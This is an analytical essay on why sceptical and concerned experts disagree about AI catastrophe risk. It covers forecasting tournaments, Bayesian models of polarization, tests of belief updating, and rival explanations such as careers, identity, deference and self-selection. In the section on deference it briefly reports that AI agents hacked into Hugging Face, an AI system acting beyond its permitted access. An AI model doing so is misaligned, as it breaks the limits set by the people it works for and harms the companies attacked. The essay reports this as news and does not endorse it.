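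Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100 (sceptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the concerned 88 percent). But the median sceptic's date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the median concerned participant's was 2045. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that AI's physical skills would lag behind its mental ones. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent among the concerned.

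### Opposite starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace many of these disagreements to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents, and inferred that people would be in similar danger from more intelligent beings. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that humanity would soon die out, and the concerned applied it to the claim that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer.

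One concerned participant pointed out that the groups also multiplied different probabilities. Sceptics listed the steps that would have to go wrong for people to die out, while the concerned group listed the steps that would have to go right for people to survive. With four independent steps at 50 percent each, the first method gives about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe and the second about 94 percent. People could therefore agree that every step was uncertain and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treated as the default.

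The groups also disagreed about evidence. The concerned gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Eight weeks of discussion produced many arguments but few new observations, so it was a poor way to persuade people who distrust such arguments.

### Whether forecasting accuracy favoured either camp

Real events also gave the camps shared evidence. In September 2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with the known answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

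The experts did better on AI, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to the scores that AI systems reached on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

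Across four questions, including the one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. On each question, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have done badly on all four, so the true ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

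These results favour the experts' forecasts of AI's pace, but they don't settle who is right about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so neither camp has proved more accurate so far. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Simple rules, such as assuming no change, did better than individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

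More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

### How forecasts moved as AI improved

In summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the LEAP panel's organisers asked participants how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Participants divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how forecasts changed by giving the average expected level among people who answered both times.

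| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average answers of experts and superforecasters both rose, but the superforecasters' rose faster, so the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Both groups moved further from the public, but this was not polarization, because the public's average rose too. Individual changes varied more than the averages suggest, with 15 percent of participants rising by more than one level, 11 percent falling by more than one, and the rest staying within one level of their first answer.

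By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. The median forecast in both groups was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

These figures concern AI's impact, not its risk. A technology as important as agriculture could be very good or very bad, and in the same survey 70 percent of superforecasters and 58 percent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. The two groups are also not the same as the sceptical and concerned camps. The results show that people with different backgrounds can shift their views in the same direction in response to AI progress, but the survey didn't track whether their estimates of catastrophe risk also moved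 closer together.

### One talk, different reactions

The Harvard event on 11 March 2026 tested the effect of hearing the case for catastrophe. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Soares also took questions from the audience. He and Kestin wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

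Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The table groups them by how much they said they had already known about the arguments, and omits one person who had known nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Rose | Fell | Average change in percentage points |
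|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The first three groups moved in the same direction, and newcomers moved furthest. Familiarity with the subject did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the event, but afterwards people who knew the subject better were less worried on average (a correlation of −0.25). The event therefore created a disagreement between newcomers and people who knew the subject well.

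A Bayesian would expect newcomers to move more, since people who have already heard an argument learn less from hearing it again. But the newcomers may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, and the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. It also relied on people's own descriptions of their familiarity, which they gave only after the event.

If the self-described experts really became less worried while everyone else became more worried, the event polarized its audience. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more ready to appreciate one counterargument, that AI trained on human writing might be better able to understand human values. However, only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so this is very weak evidence of polarization.

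## Whether rational explanations of polarization can be tested

If the Harvard event really polarized its audience, a theorist could explain this without supposing that anyone reasoned badly. The self-described experts might have held a background belief that made the speaker's arguments count as evidence against the speaker's conclusion. But the theorist could have explained the opposite result just as easily, and a theory that can fit any result doesn't explain the one that occurred.

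### A model for any two people

Suppose that after reading the same report, one expert's credence in catastrophe rises from 20 to 40 percent and another's falls from 5 to 1 percent. To make both of them Bayesians, a modeller can invent a background claim Z, which both experts treat as unrelated to catastrophe before they read the report. If Z is true, the report had a 90 percent chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. If Z is false, these figures are the other way round. For someone whose credence in Z is z, the report's likelihood ratio is

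(0.1 + 0.8z) / (0.9 − 0.8z)

The factor by which the odds change can take any value from 1/9 to 9. The first expert's odds rose by a factor of 2.7, which fits a credence in Z of 78 percent. The second expert's odds fell to about a fifth, which fits 8 percent. For bigger changes, the modeller can replace 90 and 10 percent with more extreme figures. The method fails only if someone gives up a belief they held with complete certainty.

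Psychologists have argued about this freedom for years. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, observed that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without describing the mental processes that produce it. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and goals in so many arbitrary ways that their models become unfalsifiable. They call the results "just so" stories, mathematical analyses that can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

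In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that critics were confusing a framework with a model. Nobody can directly refute a framework such as Bayesian psychology or the germ theory of disease. Scientists keep it if its models make new predictions that come true, and drop it if the models need constant patching. They also argued that rival theories have just as many adjustable parts, but that Bayesians have to state theirs openly, so researchers can measure a prior instead of choosing one that fits. Bowers and Davis answered that, in practice, researchers treat a model's success as evidence that people are close to optimal.

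Both sides are partly right about whether rational explanations of polarization can be tested. The claim that rational people can polarize is part of the framework, and no survey of AI experts could refute it. A model makes a more specific prediction that could fail, such as that the next patched deception will make experts who already believe K more worried and experts who doubt K less worried. If that prediction came true, it would show only that the experts changed their minds in line with their background beliefs, not that those beliefs were reasonable.

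### Belief change that seems to resist any model

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, argues that some changes of belief have no Bayesian explanation. His main example is a 1975 study in which Daniel Batson gave people an article reporting that, in newly discovered letters, the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who rejected the article kept their faith unchanged, while those who accepted it became more convinced that Jesus was the Son of God. Mandelbaum thinks that no choice of priors could make the second group's response Bayesian. He attributes it to a "psychological immune system" that adjusts beliefs to protect people's sense of who they are.

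His claim is logically too strong. A Bayesian believer who accepts the article as true must lose confidence only if they think it is less likely to be true if their faith is correct than if it is wrong. By Mandelbaum's account, Batson asked whether people believed the article and then measured their faith again, so he had no likelihood ratio to compare with the change in faith. A modeller could still invent a background claim under which the letters supported Christianity, but it would be far-fetched, and the kind of story that Bowers and Davis complain about.

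The evidence is also thin. In *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, Haydar (2025) points out that only 12 believers accepted the article, and that all the participants came from one youth programme for high-school girls. He cites later experiments by Wood and Porter, who looked for similar reactions on 52 issues among more than 10,100 people and found none.

Haydar suggests that people reason from a remembered sample of the evidence, which favours the evidence that first formed the belief. A believer could then say she accepts the article but not draw on it when she next thinks about her faith. This saves the Bayesian account by adding an earlier stage that nobody has measured, which brings back the flexibility that critics object to. Mandelbaum's theory has the same weakness because, as Haydar says, it leaves unclear when the psychological immune system will start to work.

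Measuring priors can expose a weak model. To explain the capital punishment experiment, Jern and his colleagues assumed that supporters and opponents each thought most experts probably disagreed with them. Mandelbaum doubts this, because people usually overestimate how many others share their views. A researcher could check by asking both sides what they think most experts believe. Jern and his colleagues also admit, in a passage Mandelbaum quotes, that their networks can't explain a study of theories about the Kennedy assassination, in which people with strong opinions moved apart and people with weak ones did not.

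### How much a Bayesian should change her mind

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of Bayesian updating that does not require knowing people's priors, likelihoods or evidence. The test compares movement in a person's credence, p, with the fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50 percent and zero at certainty. The paper proves that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

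The proof needs only a line of algebra. For a change from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. By Reflection, the expected value of q is p, so the right side is zero on average.

Consider a forecaster who gives catastrophe 5 percent. Her uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is also the total movement she should expect before the question is settled. A single swing from 5 to 40 percent contributes 0.35² = 0.1225, more than two and a half times as much. Reflection allows such a swing, but gives it a probability of at most one in eight. Suppose she has exactly that chance of rising to 40 percent and will otherwise fall to zero:

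Expected movement: 1/8 × 0.1225 + 7/8 × 0.0025 = 0.0175

Expected fall in uncertainty: 0.0475 − 1/8 × 0.24 = 0.0175

If a forecaster's estimate rose from 5 percent to 40 percent and then returned to 5, the squared changes would add up to 0.245, but she would be no more certain than when she started. A Bayesian would make that round trip at most 8 percent of the time. If 30 out of 100 forecasters made it, each on an unrelated question, they could not all be Bayesians.

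A single forecaster's path proves much less. Among 100 perfect Bayesians, up to eight could make the round trip because they happened to meet misleading evidence, and an observer looking for unstable forecasters would notice those eight. If one person made the trip many times, misleading evidence would be a less plausible explanation.

However little one person's credence moves, that is never evidence that she is irrational. Suppose someone is 50 percent sure that a catastrophe will happen before 2100 and thinks it could come in any year. As years pass without one, her credence falls towards zero in small steps, and her total movement (the sum of the squared yearly changes) is less than 0.004. She is a good Bayesian even though she looks complacent, because a catastrophe would have sent her credence straight to 100 percent. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point with a politician who might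 commit a gaffe on any day before an election.

The next table gives movement as a percentage of the fall in uncertainty, so a Bayesian would score about 100. The first three rows come from a 2019 version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper. The last comes from *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025), which applied the test to a survey of Americans' wage expectations.

| Whose beliefs | Movement relative to fall in uncertainty |
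|---|---|
| 3,408 forecasters on 291 geopolitical events | 120% |
| A website's algorithm for predicting baseball games | 93% |
| Betting market prices during sports matches | 105% |
| Survey respondents on their future wages | 518% |

The forecasters' beliefs moved roughly 20% too much. Those whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second, so the tendency seems to be a lasting trait. Random reporting errors could produce extra movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess.

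How much people change their estimates is evidence of which errors they are making. People who overreact to news or forget their earlier evidence change their estimates too much, while people who underreact or cling to their first impression usually change them too little. The same person can do both: *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports experiments and market data in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Frequent minor news about AI might therefore make experts' estimates fluctuate too much, while a major result might change them too little.

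### Why motives are hard to see

Someone can pass Augenblick and Rabin's test and still hold a belief because it suits them. Suppose two sceptics both put the probability of catastrophe at 2 percent, one after studying the evidence and the other because her career depends on AI being safe. If both update by Bayes' rule on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, they both move to about 9 percent. The second sceptic's motive affected her prior but not how she updated, so the test doesn't detect it.

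This problem, called observational equivalence, undermines many well-known experiments. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two common designs. In one, researchers attach the same method to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as Kahan and colleagues did with the handgun table. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Both designs change more than the participants' motives. An unwelcome conclusion is usually also a surprising one, and Lilley and Wheaton (2024) note that discarding information far from what one expected can be rational.

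Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, show how easily the usual evidence of bias can mislead. Participants who read about real American ballot proposals rated reasons that matched their prior opinion as more persuasive, and their own party's endorsement influenced them more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. People who sincerely think their party supports better policies would respond in the same way, so neither result establishes bias.

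### Designs that separate motive from inference

One solution is to send people a message from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about its source's honesty. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked people for their median guess about a politically sensitive fact, a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the true figure was either higher or lower than their guess. By their own estimate, a source that always told the truth and one that always lied were equally likely to say "higher". The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the source's honesty, whatever the person believed beforehand. People nevertheless trusted sources more when the message suited their politics, on topics including climate change, immigration and gun laws. Different priors can't explain this, so it is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than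 the capital punishment experiment.

Researchers could adapt this to AI by asking experts to estimate what share of planted deceptive behaviours a team of testers found. A source would then tell each expert that the true share was higher or lower than their median estimate. If sceptics trusted the source more when it said "higher", and concerned experts trusted it more when it said "lower", background beliefs about testing would not explain the difference.

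Little and Nunnari wanted a test that works with more natural information, so they varied the order in which people received it. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion in either order. If a motive distorts how people read the evidence, learning what they are supposed to want should matter more when it comes first. In their first study, the order of party endorsements and reasons made no such difference. In the second, they randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Those arguing for it were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it if they learned their side after reading the evidence, and nearly 12 percent more likely if they learned it before.

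The arguing task seems to have created the motive, since the second study gave no party information. This is a reason to look for motivated reasoning among AI experts on either side who debate in public. But order can affect memory for reasons other than motive, and Little and Nunnari's direct test of memory found only a small, non-significant effect.

Another design asks people, before the evidence arrives, how likely each possible result would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it weren't. In each case, the probabilities must add up to 100 percent. So if the sceptical expert in the patched-deception example said the report was more likely if no catastrophe was coming, she would have to accept that a test that found nothing would be mildly bad news. If she still became less worried after such a test, she would be contradicting her own figures, but researchers couldn't tell from this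 whether a motive caused the error.

Researchers can also randomise incentives. Haydar cites experiments in which small payments for correct answers made partisans' answers more moderate, which suggests that some had been cheering for their side instead of reporting what they believed. Paying for accuracy is harder with a question like whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but it would work for questions that resolve within a year or two.

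Little and Nunnari also describe a study in which Lilley and Wheaton compared how people respond to information presented as fact and as a hypothetical. People have less reason to resist a hypothetical. Participants updated less when the information was presented as fact, especially when it was unfavourable.

### What ambiguous evidence does to the tests

Dorst allows rational people to violate Reflection when their evidence is ambiguous, so a failed test would no longer show that someone had reasoned badly. Even a passed test would reveal little about the drift he predicts. In his word search, Haley's rational credence starts at 50 percent and should average 58 percent afterwards, but she still passes the test because her expected movement and her expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.083. The test multiplies any average drift by 2p − 1, where p is the starting credence, so it can't detect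 drift in a first step from 50 percent. Checking whether credences rise on average would detect it.

Over many searches, Haley's credence that most of the coins landed heads rises from 46 to 97 percent. If it rose in ten equal steps, her movement would be only about 12 percent of the reduction in her uncertainty. People who cling to a first impression also tend to move too little, so the test could not distinguish Dorst's rational drift from ordinary confirmation bias.

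His theory still makes testable predictions, such as that drift should shrink once people learn how often they miss things. Researchers can also check whether people become more accurate as they drift, though not about catastrophe risk, because nobody can yet score those estimates. Allowing for ambiguous evidence makes the theory too hard to test if the only sign of ambiguity is that people drifted after seeing the evidence. This is less of a problem if researchers say beforehand which evidence is ambiguous and which way people will drift.

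### Testing forecasts of AI risk

Augenblick and Rabin's test suits AI risk in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to know the outcome. It compares movement and uncertainty in people's beliefs over any period, so researchers could apply it to estimates of catastrophe by 2100 long before then. It is unclear whether anyone has done so.

The main obstacle is that experts react to the same news. If a thousand experts double their estimates after the same breakthrough, their revisions are closer to one independent observation than a thousand. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this in their statistics and had data on 291 events. A panel such as LEAP would need to ask many separate AI questions repeatedly, not just the one about catastrophe.

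A second problem is that changes between small probabilities add little to the movement the test measures. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement in the data is at least 3. Each change contributes its square, so a change from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.0025, and 1,200 such changes would be enough. A change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds one millionth, so a study of sceptics would need three million such changes. Measuring uncertainty by entropy would give more weight to changes near zero.

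Noise would also matter more. If each answer differs from the person's real credence by about 2 percentage points, the noise adds about 0.0008 to the apparent excess at every step, twice the movement from a genuine 2-point change.

For credences below 50 percent, excess movement means that estimates tend to rise on average. Checking the direction of change in each camp would therefore be a more direct test. If the estimates of the concerned kept rising and those of the sceptics kept falling, over many questions with separate sources of news, that would be evidence of predictable polarization. Danenberg notes that polarization on combinations of questions is harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating than polarization on each question separately, so it would be informative too.

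The cruxes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration could provide another test. As those events happen or fail to happen, researchers could ask the same people for new estimates and compare them with the estimates they had said they would give. Other news could also change these estimates, so researchers would need to ask soon after each event, and to ask what else had changed the person's mind.

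## Bias, identity and self-selection as rival explanations of the AI risk camps

Tests of how people update their beliefs cannot show why experts began with such different estimates of AI risk. Some experts may believe what suits their careers, or what their friends believe. The camps could also have formed by self-selection, if people who already feared AI chose to study its dangers and people who already liked it chose to build it. Critics can use each of these explanations against either camp.

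### Money and careers

A reputation for dangerous technology can be profitable. Investors may want a share in a company whose systems seem so powerful, and a large company can meet strict safety rules more easily than its smaller rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both companies have kept issuing warnings while releasing bigger models and filing to go public. Staff at safety charities also depend on donors who think the danger is real.

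Sceptics have interests too, since safety rules could hurt chip makers and companies that let anyone download their models. The heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. One complaint is that he exaggerates the dangers of open models, which compete with Anthropic's. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks the people on its chart who build or fund AI systems, and notes that a conflict of interest doesn't imply dishonesty.

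If company leaders exaggerated the danger for profit, they should be less worried in private. In an internal memo in 2022, Amodei gave a 20 to 30 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity. The memo came to light through court records, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Elsewhere he has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 percent. The similar figures suggest that he means what he says, although leaders also write memos to motivate their staff. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weaker evidence, because companies have legal reasons to tell investors about anything that could go wrong.

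Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest models, and that some want training to stop altogether. Employees who own shares would probably lose money if their company held back its best models, so financial interest should lead them to play down the danger. But the report relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, not a survey, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Staff have also seen how the unreleased models behave, so their worry may reflect evidence that outsiders lack.

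A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more shares, so financial interest is a poor explanation for this pattern too. The pattern could instead reflect who joined first, since Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. But some employees who spoke to Mills thought that executives, the most senior people, had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

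Self-interest also explains little of the superforecasters' scepticism. Most are generalists with no obvious stake in the AI industry, yet in the 2022 tournament they gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts did.

A forecast may be right even when the people making it have a stake in it. Leaders of AI companies have predicted much faster progress than the median expert on the LEAP panel, which can look like salesmanship. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. In 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

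### Comparing professions, and insiders with the public

If careers shaped experts' views, professions with different interests should give different forecasts. In November 2025, LEAP's organisers compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy staff on the panel's first three sets of questions. They found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, when chance alone would produce about 20. They concluded that the professions did not differ systematically.

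This counts against the idea that economists are sceptical because they are economists, or that people in industry are optimistic because their salaries depend on AI. It is weaker evidence about the camps, because the questions concerned AI's progress and effects, not catastrophe. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison provides little evidence about the people with the most at stake. The groups were also small. With about 75 people in each, a simple comparison would detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation only half the time.

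Field's survey found a large difference between the few safety researchers and everyone else on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety research is the specialism people are most likely to enter because of what they already think about the risk.

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults for *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91 percent of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Staff also expected AI to be able to do far more of their own work by then. In both groups, people who expected this also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

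A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the researchers think the two groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the labour market. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff but only 26 percent of the public said it cuts the time needed for a suitable task by at least three quarters. This fits a Bayesian explanation in which people reason the same way from different evidence.

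But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and those who work there have a financial reason to hope for it. The agreement about present abilities is slight evidence against wishful thinking, since we might expect staff who overrated AI's future to overrate its present too. However, present abilities are easier to check, so there is less room for wishful thinking about them.

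### Labels and loyalty

People in the debate call those who expect catastrophe "doomers" and those who want AI developed as fast as possible "accelerationists". These labels can make an estimate a sign of which camp someone belongs to. One expert's P(doom) has almost no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, but changing it could hurt the expert personally. A safety researcher who went from 20 percent to 0.1 percent might lose friends and the sense that her work matters, and a professor who moved the other way might face ridicule from his department. Both would have the incentives that Kahan and colleagues describe in their account of identity-protective reasoning.

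At least one participant in the 2022 tournament suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. But some sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did not treat a low estimate as a sign of group loyalty. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One objected to being classed as a sceptic because he considered himself concerned about risk. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25 percent chance.

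The concerned camp also has divided loyalties. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company over safety. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. The protesters and the company agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about whether to keep building it. Loyalty to Anthropic therefore can't explain the protesters' worry, though they may still identify with a wider movement that takes the danger for granted.

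Evidence from politics suggests that strong allegiances need not make people much more rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, studied 6,181 Americans and found that people with more extreme political views changed their beliefs only slightly less in response to evidence. However, the participants did not have jobs that depended on what they concluded, as an AI expert might.

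### Deference within a community

Experts can't check every argument themselves, so they rely on colleagues. This is reasonable, but it can make a community overconfident if its members treat borrowed opinions as independent ones.

Suppose an expert who puts catastrophe at 2 percent learns that ten respected colleagues have become convinced that it is coming. Each was twice as likely to become convinced if it is coming than if it isn't. If the colleagues made up their minds separately, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and she should raise her estimate to 95 percent. If nine of them copied the tenth, the ratio is only 2, and she should raise it to 4 percent. An expert who mistakes copying for independent judgement could therefore become nearly certain on very little evidence. Ten sceptical colleagues who copied one another could mislead her just as badly in the other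 direction, taking her from 2 percent to 0.002 percent.

The Washington Post article describes conditions at Anthropic in which this could happen. Amodei addresses the staff at length twice a month, and his essays and talks have made several beliefs seem obvious inside the company, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. These three beliefs have little logical connection, so a shared source could plausibly explain why someone holds all of them. However, the article draws on interviews with a little over a dozen people and doesn't show how many employees do.

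Events also seem to change minds. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this began a broader shift in thinking about safety at the AI labs. People who only repeated their leaders' opinions would not have changed their minds until the leaders did, but one source's impression can't establish who changed first.

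For both camps in the 2023 collaboration, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect either deference or trust in the peers' reasons. Researchers could help separate the two by telling experts that a respected colleague had changed their estimate, with or without giving the colleague's reasons. They could also vary whether experts answered in private or in front of their peers. If experts changed their estimates more when their peers were watching, they would be conforming as well as learning.

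### Personality

The sceptics in the 2023 project spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails than the concerned participants. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests the sceptics may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the project's report guessed that the concerned participants might score higher on openness to experience, a trait that includes interest in new and unusual ideas. More open people might give more weight to long theoretical arguments about events that have never happened.

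A simpler explanation for the first observation is that most of the sceptics had come from the 2022 tournament, which required months of forecasting. The concerned participants had not gone through that selection, and some may have had less free time. No one in the project measured openness, and the institute leaves personality and social factors to future research.

Even a fairly strong link between openness and risk estimates would leave much of the gap unexplained. The tournament's estimates of extinction risk had a standard deviation of roughly 4 in natural log-odds. If openness had a correlation of 0.3 with those estimates, and the experts were one standard deviation more open than the superforecasters, openness would account for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of log-odds. That is a little over half of the 2.1-unit gap between the two groups' medians, and less than a quarter of the 5.3-unit gap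 in the 2023 project.

Personality can also fit within a Bayesian explanation. An open person might start with a higher prior for strange outcomes and still update correctly. Openness would be a bias only if it led people to misjudge how strong the evidence was.

### Who enters and who stays

Self-selection is the easiest of these processes to observe, and it works in both directions. People who like AI are more likely to go into the field. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that 69 percent of AI experts expected AI to benefit the economy, compared with 21 percent of the American public. For medical care, the figures were 84 percent and 44 percent. The experts' knowledge and interests could also produce these differences.

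Some people who worry about AI came to the debate through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose members came to see AI as a neglected danger. Many of Anthropic's early staff came from the movement. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. For the 2023 project, people from the movement helped recommend the concerned participants. So both studies were partly comparing social circles when they compared experts with superforecasters.

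Employers select people too. Anthropic used a "culture interview" to screen recruits, even for back-office jobs, and one hiring manager compared it, perhaps jokingly, to an interview for a cult. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that the company has also asked candidates about money because Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. This could keep out people who care mainly about pay, but candidates can guess which answer the company wants.

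Selection can continue after people join. In the tournament, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Suppose that 100 experts start, 50 of them worried about AI. If 35 of the worried experts and 14 of the others stay, the dropout rate is 51 percent and the share of worried experts rises from 50 to 71 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Something like this happened only if the experts who left had lower estimates of the risk than those who stayed. Those who left may just have been busier. Most experts, unlike the superforecasters, were also not used to forecasting contests that last months.

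Selection can't explain all the high estimates. AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, and the median estimate was still 5 percent among researchers who had thought little about the subject. Selection also doesn't explain why people held different views before they chose a field or agreed to take part in a survey.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations on five observations from surveys and from the exchanges between the camps. "Linked cruxes" means that people who give a worrying answer to one important question tend to give worrying answers to other important questions.

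| Explanation | Little convergence after debate | Parallel movement after new events | Linked cruxes | Broad spread of estimates | Peers as cruxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating from different priors | Yes, if the arguments are familiar | Yes, if both camps read the events alike | Yes, if the questions share a background belief | Yes | Yes, if peers seem well informed |
| Money and careers | Yes | Yes, but unwelcome news has less effect | Only where the answers affect income | Mainly between employers | No |
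| Group identity | Yes | Yes, but unwelcome news has less effect | Yes, even on unrelated questions | Mainly between groups | Yes |
| Deference | Yes, if the camps follow different people | Yes, if both camps' leaders move | Yes, even on unrelated questions | Mainly between groups | Yes |
| Personality | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one trait affects several answers | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Self-selection alone | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Yes, when a survey pools the groups | Yes, when a survey pools the groups | No clear prediction |

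Nearly every explanation predicts that the camps will fail to persuade each other, so this failure is poor evidence of bias, even though people cite it most often. It is almost as uninformative that both camps move in the same direction, because someone who discounts unwelcome news will usually still move in the right direction, only less far. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their forecasts of AI's impact by more than the experts did, so they don't seem to have resisted the news, but those forecasts didn't concern catastrophe.

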